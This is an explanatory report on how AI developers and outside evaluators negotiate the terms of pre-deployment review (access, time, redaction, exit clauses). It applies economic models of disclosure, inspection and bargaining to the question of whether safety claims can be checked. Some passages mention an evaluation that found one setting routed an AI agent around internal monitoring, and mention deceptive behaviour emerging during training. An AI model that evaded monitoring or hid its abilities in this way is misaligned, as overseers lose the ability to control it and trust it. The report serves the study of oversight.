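# Negotiated review of AI systems before deployment, and whether safety claims can be checked

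## What is negotiated before an AI system is reviewed, and when a safety claim can be checked

In a pre-deployment review, someone outside the company that built an AI system tests or assesses it before the company releases it or puts it to a new use. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, now cite such reviews when they explain why a release is acceptable. Their explanations rest on safety claims, which are statements about what a system can or will do, or about how well its safeguards work. A developer might state that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or that its filters stop nearly every request for such help.

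Outsiders can rarely check claims like these on their own. Before release, the system runs only on the developer's servers, and even after release, much of the relevant evidence stays in internal files. A reviewer therefore has to ask for access, and the developer usually attaches conditions. They negotiate which model the reviewer will test, with what tools and for how long, and what the reviewer may publish. These terms of review, set before testing begins, determine much of what anyone can learn. The question is whether bargaining over these terms makes safety claims easier or harder to check.

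### The parties

The developer often negotiates with an evaluator, an organisation that tests models or assesses claims and cannot compel access. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which is funded by donations. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free. Other evaluators take fees. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers all its outside assessors compensation that never depends on the result, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

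Governments have their own testing bodies, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that their work before release has found safety problems that developers then fixed. But these bodies test by agreement and cannot order a company to hand over a model.

A regulator with legal powers is in a different position. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Rules requiring outside review of frontier AI are only beginning to appear. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites two: an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories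 to bring in qualified external evaluators. Under both, the developer engages the reviewer, so the two still have to agree on terms.

Much of what is treated as regulatory review of frontier AI is voluntary and rests on agreements. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, only a few developers took part, mostly under individually drafted, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public usually could not see.

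### The terms of review

The first thing to negotiate is scope, including whose tests count. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes several kinds of engagement. In a confirmatory assessment, the reviewer examines the developer's own tests and whether the results support the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, the reviewer uses its own methods, which may find risks that the developer's tests were not designed to catch. Developers also hire outsiders to add expertise to the internal team. That work need not test any safety claim, though readers of a launch announcement may not notice the difference. Scope also determines whether the reviewer examines only the model or also the company around it. A reviewer limited to the model cannot find out whether staff act on the alarms it triggers.

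The model version matters because findings apply to the version the reviewer tested. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may keep changing a model during a review of several weeks, so the released system may differ from the one the evaluators saw. Earlier snapshots are also useful to reviewers, because signs of deceptive behaviour can appear midway through training and leave no visible trace in the finished model.

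The parties also negotiate whether the reviewer tests the system with its safeguards on or off. Released systems usually have training that makes them refuse harmful requests, plus filters on what goes in and comes out. Testing with these on shows how well the product resists misuse, while testing with them off shows what the underlying model could do for someone who got past them. For tests without safeguards, some developers supply a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI has let outside organisations test cyber and biological risks both with and without its mitigations. Comparing the two is useful because a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model has the ability.

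A reviewer's access can range from querying the model to inspecting its internals. Under query-only ("black-box") access, the reviewer sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. How much this reveals depends partly on the number of attempts. If a model gives dangerous help once in a thousand tries, the chance that *n* independent tries expose it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 39% for 500 tries and 95% for 3,000. This is the simplest example of a detection probability, the chance that a review exposes a false claim under the agreed terms. The probability is zero if the reviewer never tries the kind of prompt that elicits the dangerous help.

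"Grey-box" access gives the reviewer a partial view of the model's workings. The reviewer may see log-probabilities, the model's numerical odds for each next piece of text, and can use them to estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. The reviewer may also be allowed to fine-tune the model, a short burst of extra training that can bring out hidden abilities. "White-box" access extends to all of the model's internal states, and tests that intervene on these have uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting missed. Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues, who describe these forms of access, acknowledge that log-probabilities alone can let a skilled outsider reconstruct details of a model's architecture.

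Company records can show what no amount of prompting can, including what dangerous material was in the training data, which internal tests gave conflicting results, and whether the developer tried hard to draw out an ability before concluding that the model lacked it. A developer may hand over full reports and transcripts, or it may only give its word, as OpenAI did in one of METR's evaluations when it attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. But documents describe a system as its designers intended it, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and the running system may differ. In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR found that changing a single setting routed an agent's activity around the monitoring altogether, which a policy document would be unlikely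 to show.

Interviews with staff help to close the same gap. Engineers know things that nobody has written down, and a reviewer can compare their accounts with the official one. But staff may hold back, or move sensitive conversations to channels the reviewer cannot see. Nobody can list in advance all the access that an unexpected finding will require, so Charnock and colleagues, in the paper on embedded assessments, want agreements to include a procedure for requesting more access partway through a review.

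The time available limits what evaluators can check. The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. With three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, build the software a model needs to act as an agent, or rerun tests that failed.

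Publication terms mainly affect what people other than the reviewer can learn. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has released show that assessors need its written approval before they publish. Its confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work based on those models, and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says the approval is meant to protect confidentiality and check accuracy, and several assessors have published detailed reports after such a review. But a company could use the same requirement to hold back an unwelcome finding, and keeping the contract terms confidential makes it hard for readers to learn what the assessor could not do.

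A redaction right lets the developer remove non-public information from the reviewer's report. A narrow right might cover security details and trade secrets, while a broad one covers anything not already public. An exit clause lets the developer block the findings altogether. In the version that *Embedded Assessments* describes, the purpose and dates of the review still become public. A silent exit would keep even those private. Where developers can exit silently, the published reviews may be more favorable than the full set, and readers can't tell by how much.

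Finally, the parties negotiate what happens after the review. They may agree only that the reviewer will hand over the findings, or they may require the reviewer to take serious concerns to a named executive, the board or a government body. If the terms include a follow-up visit, the reviewer can also learn whether a repair works. These terms affect the rest of the negotiation, because a developer that must delay a release after a bad result has more reason to resist a thorough test.

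### Three questions about a safety claim

Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system. A review can therefore involve a great deal of evaluation and verify nothing. Whether a particular claim is verifiable depends on three questions:

1. Is the claim precise enough to be false?
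2. Can the reviewer get the evidence?
3. Can anyone else check the reviewer?

The claim "our model is safe" is too vague to check. A claim about dangerous help can be false only if it specifies who receives the help, for which tasks, compared with what alternative, and how much help is too much. The evidence for the claim depends on the access and time evaluators are given. Whether outsiders can check it depends mostly on what is published. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets a useful standard: a report should let readers judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, let other evaluators replicate it. Some secrecy is still justified. The UK's AI Security Institute, summarising that proposal, describes "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold details such as hazardous biological data or methods that defeat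 safeguards.

A precise claim is *checkable by the reviewer* when reviewers have the evidence and access to tell whether it is true. It is *checkable by the public* when outsiders can use published material to test the claim or the reviewer's verdict on it. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much more a reviewer may be able to check than the public can. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Lucas Sato said on METR's behalf that the material redacted from the public report included details and specific wording of the checklist, and that no redaction affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers perhaps should believe that the redactions had no such effect, but they cannot confirm it.

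A reviewer can at least tell readers which conclusions they must take on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a 2026 risk report by Anthropic. METR had read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and it tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. METR has also assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Anyone can download those models, so another team could repeat the tests, but neither team could say much about how the companies trained the models.

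### One claim under three sets of terms

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no meaningful help with breaking into company networks through flaws in web software. The developer, the claim and the numbers in this example are invented.

| Terms | Precise enough to be false? | Can the reviewer get the evidence? | Can anyone else check the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of queries, safeguards on, free publication | No | Enough to expose a failure, too little to confirm the claim | Largely, once the product is on sale |
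| One month, safeguards off, publication with the developer's approval | Yes, once the parties agree on a threshold | Yes, for the model's underlying ability | In part |
| Full access to records and staff, most evidence redacted | Yes for the reviewer, perhaps not for readers | Yes, including on how the developer tested | Hardly at all |

Given one week, the reviewer sends several hundred prompts and the model refuses them all. The model may be unable to help, it may be able to help but refuse, or the reviewer may have missed the wording that works, so the review establishes little about the claim. A working attack would have been strong evidence against the claim, although the developer could still have replied that the help was not "meaningful", a word nobody had defined. The reviewer is free to publish every prompt, and anyone can then try them on the released product, so the public can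 check the review almost as well as the reviewer could.

A month of testing without safeguards is expensive, so both sides want to know beforehand what they are measuring. They agree to reword the claim to say that people with basic security training complete at most 5 percentage points more of a fixed set of tasks with the model than without it. A test could show this to be false. Suppose the testers succeed in 30% of attempts on their own and 45% with the model. With 40 independent attempts in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 21 points, too wide to tell whether the claim is true. With 400 in each group it is about 7 points, and the claim is false. A longer review makes it possible to run 400 attempts per group. The test doesn't show whether the product's safeguards would have blocked the help, so the developer may fall back on a claim about those safeguards,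 which needs a separate test. Outsiders can examine whatever design and figures the developer approves for publication, but they cannot rerun the experiment because the developer never releases the version without safeguards.

A reviewer with full access to records reads the internal test logs, including runs that the developer left out of its public account, and engineers explain how hard they tried to draw out the ability. The reviewer can confirm that the tested version is the one about to ship, and may discover that the developer's tests were too weak to support its claim. If the records are accurate and complete, this reviewer can probably judge the claim better than anyone else outside the company. The public report, however, contains little more than a verdict. If the threshold is also redacted, readers cannot tell what the verdict means.

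An agreement could in principle combine full records, a published threshold, and a statement of whether each redaction affects the conclusions. Whether a developer would sign it depends on bargaining.

### Two expectations

One expectation is that bargaining weakens review. The argument starts from the disagreement payoff, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Where no law requires a review, a developer that walks away can still release its model, while the evaluator has nothing to test until the release and may not be invited again. The developer can then hold out for terms that make bad findings unlikely to emerge or be shared, such as a short visit, testing with safeguards on, or a broad right to redact. It can also choose when to be reviewed, and Charnock and colleagues warn in the embedded-assessment paper that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when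 they expect favourable findings.

The evaluator's weak position is also a reason to expect negotiation to help. If nobody can order a review, the realistic alternative to a compromised one is often no review at all, and concessions on secrecy may persuade the developer to admit a reviewer. According to the same paper, redaction rights and exit clauses can make developers more willing to take part. Bargaining may also produce better tests, because two technical teams can work out which logs the company keeps and which experiment would settle a given claim, things an official drafting a general rule can hardly know. The evaluator may have more bargaining power if the developer expects to face a rule or penalty when no agreement is reached.

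If bargaining weakens review, developers should win concessions on the terms that would expose a false claim. If it secures access, reviewers should see deeper evidence and test more precise claims than they could have without a deal.

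## Models with fully rational parties: disclosure, inspection and bargaining

Around 1980, economists studying sellers and buyers worked out much of the logic that applies to safety claims made by developers to regulators. Their models assume fully rational parties, who draw every valid inference from what they see and always choose what serves them best. Nobody behaves quite like that, but the assumption helps separate the effects of the terms of review from the effects of people's mistakes. In the simplest models there is no bargaining, and one side holds evidence and chooses what to show while the other decides what to believe.

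### Silence as bad news

Suppose a seller knows how many apples are in a closed box, and buyers know only that the box holds between zero and 100. The seller may reveal as little as it likes but cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used this example to show that the seller will reveal the exact number.

If sellers stayed silent whatever they had, buyers would expect an average box of perhaps 50 apples. A seller with 100 would therefore prove it to get a better price. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has at most 99 and lower their estimate, so a seller with 99 would also gain by speaking. The same reasoning applies to each lower number in turn, until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to speak. Economists call this process unravelling. Because of it, rational buyers assume the worst when a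 seller is silent. They treat vague statements the same way, taking "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman holds many pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. He can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product's quality than the full data would justify. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high either. Every report therefore leads the buyer to the same estimate as the full data would.

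Applied to AI, the result would make review terms much less important. A developer that had tested its model for dangerous abilities and kept quiet would look as if it had found the worst, so it would publish. A law against lying would be enough, and a law requiring disclosure would add nothing. The argument needs all of the following assumptions, however:

- The developer has the evidence, and everyone knows that it does.
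- Readers can verify whatever it shows them, at no cost.
- Showing the evidence costs the developer nothing, for instance in trade secrets.
- Everyone agrees on which results are better, and the developer always gains from looking safer.
- Readers understand the developer's motives. Naive readers, who take silence at face value, would let bad results stay hidden.

Milgrom noted that his model assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reviewer who can confirm that each document is genuine, but not that the set is complete, doesn't meet this condition.

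Grossman also considered claims that nobody can check at a reasonable cost, such as how well a manufacturer has built a car. The seller can instead offer a warranty against something everyone can later observe, such as a breakdown. In his model, even a monopolist with a poor product offers full cover, because buyers would see anything less as an attempt to mislead them. A developer could similarly promise to pay if its model caused a specified kind of harm. This would protect customers only against harms that people can trace to the model and that the developer can afford to pay for, and it would not make the safety claim any easier to check.

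### What stops unravelling

The first assumption is perhaps the least realistic for AI, since developers choose which tests to run. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the case where investors cannot tell whether a company's managers have information. Managers with bad news can then stay silent, because investors cannot rule out that they have nothing to disclose.

An invented example shows how many can hide. Suppose three developers in four have run a certain safety test, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer without a score cannot prove that it has none. Let t be the score that readers attribute to a silent developer. Developers with scores above t publish them and those with lower scores stay quiet. The silent group contains the quarter of developers with no score, whose models would average 50, and a further 0.75 × t/100 with scores averaging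 t/2. Rational readers set t equal to the average of the whole group:

t = (0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.25 + 0.75 × t/100)

The solution is t = 33.3. A quarter of all developers therefore hide a poor score, and they cannot be told apart from another quarter who never ran the test. If 99% of developers had run the test, t would fall to about 9 and few could hide a poor score.

If an exit clause leaves the purpose and dates of a review public, readers know that findings exist and can treat their absence as bad news. After a silent exit, readers can't tell whether findings were withheld or never existed. Access to internal test logs removes this uncertainty for the reviewer, but not for the public.

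A party may also stop disclosing information because the other side would use it in bargaining. If a developer reveals that an extra safeguard would cost it very little, a regulator negotiating over safeguards will ask for that one too. The developer may therefore withhold favourable information, and the regulator cannot tell whether the developer is hiding a danger or just protecting its bargaining position.

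Verification is often partial, meaning that a check can rule out some false statements but not others. Green and Laffont (1986) modelled this in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* by giving each type of party its own set of statements that it could make without being caught. In the earlier example, a week of queries with safeguards on could not distinguish a model that is unable to hack from one that is able but refuses. The developer of the first model would like to prove that it is harmless, but under these terms it has no evidence that the developer of the second couldn't also produce. Unravelling therefore stops, however suspicious the reader is. Testing without safeguards would distinguish the two models and allow unravelling to resume.

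Designers of rules normally rely on the result that any achievable outcome can also be achieved with rules that make everyone report truthfully. Green and Laffont also found that, with partial verification, this result holds in general only if, whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C. Otherwise, the best rules may have to tolerate some false reports. A regulator in that position can do better by anticipating a predictable exaggeration than by insisting on a truthful statement it cannot check.

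Even a precise requirement may be impossible to enforce from a model's outputs. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked when a regulator with only query access can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market and every compliant one in. They proved that this is possible only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant (along with a technical condition about limits). Many rules do not meet this condition. For example, a rule might require at least 75% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% and 60%, another scores 60% and 95%, and both fail. A provider that switches between them at random with equal probability scores 77.5% for each group and passes without having improved either model. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the rule was meant to protect, and the parties would do well to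 settle that before testing. Singh and colleagues take the requirement as given, so nobody in their model negotiates over it.

### Who chooses what to check

A reviewer with a week cannot read everything, even with full access. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data out of N, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the k best. If a developer has 20 independent test scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 and shows the best three, those three will average about 90, while all 20 will average about 50. A rational reader isn't fooled, but learns little about the other 17 except that none beats the lowest score shown.

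The outcome improves if the reviewer, rather than the developer, chooses what to check. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who must decide whether to accept a request that depends on two facts but can check only one. They looked for the rule that leads to the fewest wrong decisions. Suppose a release is acceptable only if the model's filters and monitoring both work, and the reviewer has time to test one. If the developer chooses, a model with a single flaw always passes, because the developer picks the part that works. If the developer claims that both work and the reviewer then tosses a coin to choose, such a model fails half the time. The reviewer has the same amount of access in both cases, so an agreement that specifies only hours and documents leaves out the important question of who chooses what to test.

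Checking also costs money, so a reviewer has to choose which claims to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor who can learn a firm's true earnings only by paying for an audit. In the best contract that he found, the firm makes a fixed payment and the investor audits only when the firm reports that it cannot pay, which is what a dishonest firm would want to report. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, reached a related conclusion for a judge who must award a single prize to one of several claimants. One favoured claimant wins without a check unless another reports a high enough value, in which case the judge checks the highest claim before awarding the prize. These results suggest that AI reviewers should concentrate on checking claims that would change their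 decision. A developer has little reason to lie when it reports a dangerous ability and accepts the resulting restrictions, but a claim that no restrictions are necessary should be checked.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, modelled how often an agency should audit applications for benefits or credit. An applicant who lies expects to receive the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. In one example, an honest report pays 1, a false one pays 2 and the penalty is 4, so lying stops being worthwhile once the agency audits a quarter of the reports, since (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25. At exactly a quarter, applicants are indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume that they then do whatever is worst for the agency, so a cautious agency should audit slightly more than a quarter. They also found that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the agency.

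### An inspection game

The same reasoning gives a rough standard for reviewing AI. In this invented example, a developer gains 10 from a false safety claim if nobody detects it and loses 40 if the review exposes it. An honest statement brings neither. With a detection probability of p, the expected gain from lying is

10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p,

which is positive only when p is below 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2. A review doesn't have to be close to certain in order to deter a false claim. It needs to catch one in five.

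In the earlier example, where a model gives dangerous help once in a thousand tries, 224 independent tries are enough to bring p to 0.2. If there is a 50% chance that the agreed scope covers the right kind of prompt, the reviewer needs 511. If the chance is below 20%, no number of tries will be enough. A developer that gives the reviewer more time in return for a narrower scope may therefore have given up nothing.

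A heavier penalty lowers the standard. If the penalty for exposure were 90 instead of 40, a p of 0.1 would deter. But developers can respond to penalties by concealing more. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) reviews several models of this response. In one, by Malik (1990), larger penalties give firms more reason to avoid detection, so the best penalty may not be the largest available. The paper also reports Heyes's (1994) finding that more frequent inspections encourage concealment, while more thorough ones encourage openness.

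So far the reviewer's effort has been fixed in advance. Suppose instead that the reviewer can decide later whether to inspect a claim, and that each inspection costs it 2, always exposes a false claim, and is worth 20 to it when it does. If developers never lied, the reviewer would save its money by not inspecting, and developers would start lying. In equilibrium the reviewer inspects 20% of claims and developers lie 10% of the time, which leaves the reviewer indifferent about inspecting and developers indifferent about lying. If the reviewer could bind itself to inspecting slightly more than 20%, the lying would stop. One way an agreement made beforehand can help, then, is by committing the reviewer as well as the developer.

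*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of commitment in a model of machine unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a trained model. An AI operator chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, knowing that thorough removal makes the trained model less accurate. An auditor chooses how many tests to run. If ε measures how lax the operator is and m is the number of tests, the chance of catching the operator is roughly 1 − e^(−mε). Ten tests at a laxness of 0.1 give a 63% chance, and so do five tests at 0.2. Because lax operators are easier to catch, when deletion requests are already numerous and fines are high, the auditor may do best to run fewer tests as requests increase further.

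Lin and colleagues then compared an auditor that keeps the number of tests secret with one that announces it before the operator acts. Secret testing cannot influence the operator's decision, so the auditor only weighs expected fines against costs. Announcing the number does influence the decision, and always gives the auditor a higher payoff. But that payoff combines money with compliance. An auditor that cares enough about money announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and operators delete less thoroughly, while one that puts more weight on compliance doesn't reduce testing in this way. The case for announcing therefore depends on what the auditor wants, and an evaluator that collects no fines is quite different from the auditor in this model. The simulations also use only a small classifier of handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters. The auditor sets the testing intensity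 itself, so the result bears on how a review should commit to a level of testing, but the model includes no negotiation.

### Bargaining over the detection probability

The developer and the reviewer now negotiate p before either knows whether the model is safe. An agreement is worth S = 6 to the developer, perhaps because customers trust a reviewed product. Deeper review exposes more of the developer's secrets, which reduces its gain from a deal by 30p, to 6 − 30p. The reviewer's gain is proportional to p. Both sides get zero if the talks fail.

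A standard prediction for such talks is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Parties with equal bargaining power settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from its disagreement payoff. Here the product is

p(6 − 30p) = 6p − 30p²,

which is largest when 6 − 60p = 0, or p = S/60 = 0.1. Both sides are better off than without a deal, and the review is still too weak to deter a false claim, which requires 0.2. Tougher negotiating could not have raised p above that level. The developer loses from any deal with p above 0.2, so 0.2 is the most that even a reviewer with all the bargaining power could obtain.

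The result changes if a breakdown in talks would lead to a penalty or a rule that lowers the developer's payoff by 9. Its gain from a deal is then 6 − 30p + 9 = 15 − 30p, and the solution is p = 15/60 = 0.25, which does deter. The deal leaves the developer 1.5 worse off than if nobody had proposed a review, but it signs because a breakdown would leave it 9 worse off.

A better outside option for the reviewer also helps, but more slowly. Suppose a regulator could reach a detection probability of r without the developer's help, by testing the product after release or by talking to former staff. The regulator's gain from a deal is then proportional to p − r. If failed talks cost the developer T, the solution becomes

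p = (6 + T)/60 + r/2,

so each extra point that the regulator could achieve alone adds half a point to the deal.

| Change to the example | Agreed p | Does it deter a false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | No |
| Failed talks cost the developer 9 | 0.25 | Yes |
| The regulator can reach 0.10 alone | 0.15 | No |
| The regulator can reach 0.10 alone, and doing so costs the developer 3 in lost secrets | 0.20 | Just |
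| Redactions halve the secrecy cost, to 15p | 0.20 | Just, if exposure still costs 40 |

If redactions halve the cost of secrecy, the agreed p doubles, so the reviewer can check twice as much, but outsiders see less of the evidence. This is the best theoretical argument for conceding on publication. It fails if the redactions cover the verdict as well as the trade secrets. If the developer can keep a bad finding from the public, exposure might cost it 5 instead of 40, and deterrence would then require a p of 10/(10 + 5), or about 0.67. A right to redact conclusions can therefore make even a thorough review useless as a deterrent.

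The example is simplified. It uses a single number to represent scope, access, time and the other terms of review, though these don't always rise and fall together. Both sides know all the payoffs, they negotiate only once, and the agreement is binding. The reviewer bears no costs and values each increase in p equally. The regulator's outside option might also matter less than the table suggests. In some standard models of offers and counter-offers, an alternative matters only if it beats the deal already on offer, so a regulator that could reach 0.10 alone would gain nothing from that option.

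The developer's expected profit from lying is also missing from the talks, although a rational developer would take it into account. With these numbers, including it makes little difference, provided nobody believes an unreviewed claim. The first result stays at 0.1, and the second stays at 0.25 as long as the chance that the model is unsafe is below 75%.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that neither side knows whether the AI system is safe, since the developer will often have a good idea. At p = 0.1, the deal is worth 3 to a developer that will make an honest claim and 8 to one that will make a false claim, because lying adds 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5. Developers that plan to lie therefore gain the most from weak terms. By the unravelling argument, rational readers would treat weak terms as a sign that the system may be unsafe, which would give honest developers a reason to offer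 strong ones. But this works only if readers can see the terms, and most of these contracts are confidential.

### Threats in the background

Environmental economists have studied bargaining under threat in more detail. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate a cut in pollution, knowing that legislation may follow if they don't agree. The agreement can leave the environment better or worse protected, depending on how likely the legislation is, who has the bargaining power, and how costly it is for the government to raise money for subsidies.

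In the example above, a threat of 9 could represent a 30% chance of a rule that costs the developer 30. If the chance of legislation falls to 10%, the threat falls to 3 and p drops to 0.15, which is no longer enough to deter. A voluntary agreement may therefore weaken when legislation becomes less likely, even if nobody changes their view of the risks.

Amacher and Malik (1996), in *Bargaining in Environmental Regulation and the Ideal Regulator*, asked what preferences society should want in a regulator who bargains with firms. These preferences matter because a stubborn regulator can get a better deal. In the example, a reviewer known to prefer no deal to any p below 0.16 would obtain 0.18, even if its real alternative were no review at all. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, considered an agency that meets the same firm in several areas of enforcement. The agency may tolerate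 violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another, which can raise total compliance. An evaluator that reviews every model from one developer could make similar exchanges, for instance by accepting a short visit now in return for access to training records next time. An outsider who saw only the short visit might wrongly conclude that the evaluator was weak.

All three papers concern bargaining over pollution or compliance with rules. They support the general point that the terms of a deal depend on what happens without one, but they don't model negotiation over how much evidence a reviewer will see.

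Threats can also affect the evidence. In Lambin and Raizonville's own model, a firm chooses how explainable to make its algorithm. Explainability helps the firm find and fix misconduct, but it may also help an auditor prove that misconduct occurred. Suppose there is a 20% chance of misconduct, the regulator audits half the time, and the fine is 100. If the auditor recognises 40% of misconduct, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 4. If a clearer algorithm raises that share to 80%, the expected fine is 8. The firm will therefore keep the algorithm obscure if the clearer version would cut its compliance costs by less than 4. Lambin and Raizonville conclude that audits may then be counterproductive, and that minimum standards of explainability, or even no audits, could work better. The model does not include negotiation, but the same incentive may lead a developer facing a strong background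 threat to agree to a thorough review and then keep records that are hard to read. Terms that specify which logs the developer must keep would limit this.

Weak rules can do harm in another way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. The two agree on how to share the revenue, then invest in safety in turn. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each unit of safety in the final product brings in 2, which the companies split equally, and each company pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2, and the general-purpose developer earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If a regulator makes the specialist alone responsible for bringing the product's safety to at least 1.8, the general-purpose developer can add nothing,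 leave the specialist to do all the work, and earn 1.8. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it complies, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

Laufer and colleagues found that this effect persists across a wide range of conditions, and that suitable standards for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off. In their model, the companies bargain with each other over revenue, while the regulator only announces a safety standard with strict penalties. The model therefore does not cover whether anyone could check that the companies had met the standard.

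However, a similar effect can occur in bargaining over review. In the first version of the example, the parties agreed on p = 0.1. Suppose a new law provides a weak official test, with a detection probability of 0.05, whenever talks fail. If customers value a pass in that test as much as a negotiated review, the developer gets 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 without negotiating. The developer would then reject any deal with p above 0.05, so the law halves the detection probability. This harm disappears if customers value the official pass at 3 or less, so it depends on customers being unable to see how weak the test is.

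### Negotiating the audit protocol

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, come closest to modelling negotiation over verifiability. They study platforms that recommend content, such as social media feeds, and regulators that judge them by a score for exposure to harmful content. A platform can improve its score by replacing a harmful post with a reworded version that the detection software misses. In one of their simulations, the platform passes the audit while showing only harmful content.

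One proposal is to group versions that mean the same thing and give each version the highest score in its group, so that switching versions no longer lowers the score. If every harmful group has a top score of at least α, the true share of harmful content cannot exceed the measured score divided by α, plus an allowance for errors in the grouping. With α = 0.85 and a permitted score of 0.20, the limit is about 24%. Scoring each version separately gives a limit of 200% in the same example, which guarantees nothing.

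This guarantee depends on the audit protocol, including the rules for deciding which versions belong together. The main model treats the protocol as fixed, with no bargaining over it. In their discussion, Burnat and Davidson sketch an earlier stage at which the platform proposes more pairs of versions as equivalent and lobbies for a lower standard of proof, and the regulator decides which proposals to accept. If the versions in a pair mean the same thing, accepting the pair can only raise the scores, so the platform gains nothing by proposing it. If one version is harmful and the other isn't, accepting the pair puts errors into the groups, and the guarantee holds only if the regulator has allowed for errors that large. They recommend that the regulator tie its decisions to a published validation target and report results under a stricter protocol alongside the agreed one, so that readers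 can see how much the concessions changed the result. Burnat and Davidson do not work out how hard a platform would push for false pairs, or whether a regulator would keep to its standard of proof under pressure.

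## Models with parties who reason imperfectly

Some of the results for fully rational parties depend on very exact reasoning. For example, readers have to infer the worst from silence, and a developer has to stop lying as soon as the detection probability passes 0.2. People with limited information, foresight or reasoning ability may do neither. Economists call these limits bounded rationality, and their models of it differ mainly in which mistake they allow.

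### How many steps people think ahead

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people each choose a number from 0 to 100. The prize went to whoever came closest to a set fraction of the group's average, for example half. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and chooses 25. Someone who expects the others to reason that way chooses 12.5, and perfectly rational players who all expect each other to be rational choose zero. In Nagel's model, a player who thinks n steps ahead chooses

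50 × fⁿ,

where f is the fraction. Models of this kind are known as level-k models, after the number of steps. When the fraction was a half, the average choice was 27 and nobody chose zero. Almost half the choices were close to one or two steps of reasoning, and no more than about 10% were at three steps or beyond.

Unravelling follows the same arithmetic. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A reader who infers nothing from silence assumes a score of 50. A reader who realises that developers above 50 will therefore publish assumes 25, and one more step of the same reasoning gives 12.5. If readers' estimates averaged 27, like the guesses in Nagel's game, every developer with a score below 27 would do better not to publish. The silent developers' true average would be 13.5, half the readers' estimate.

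Level-k models usually assume that each player expects everyone else to think exactly one step less. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assumed instead that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true proportions. The share of players who think k steps ahead is

e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

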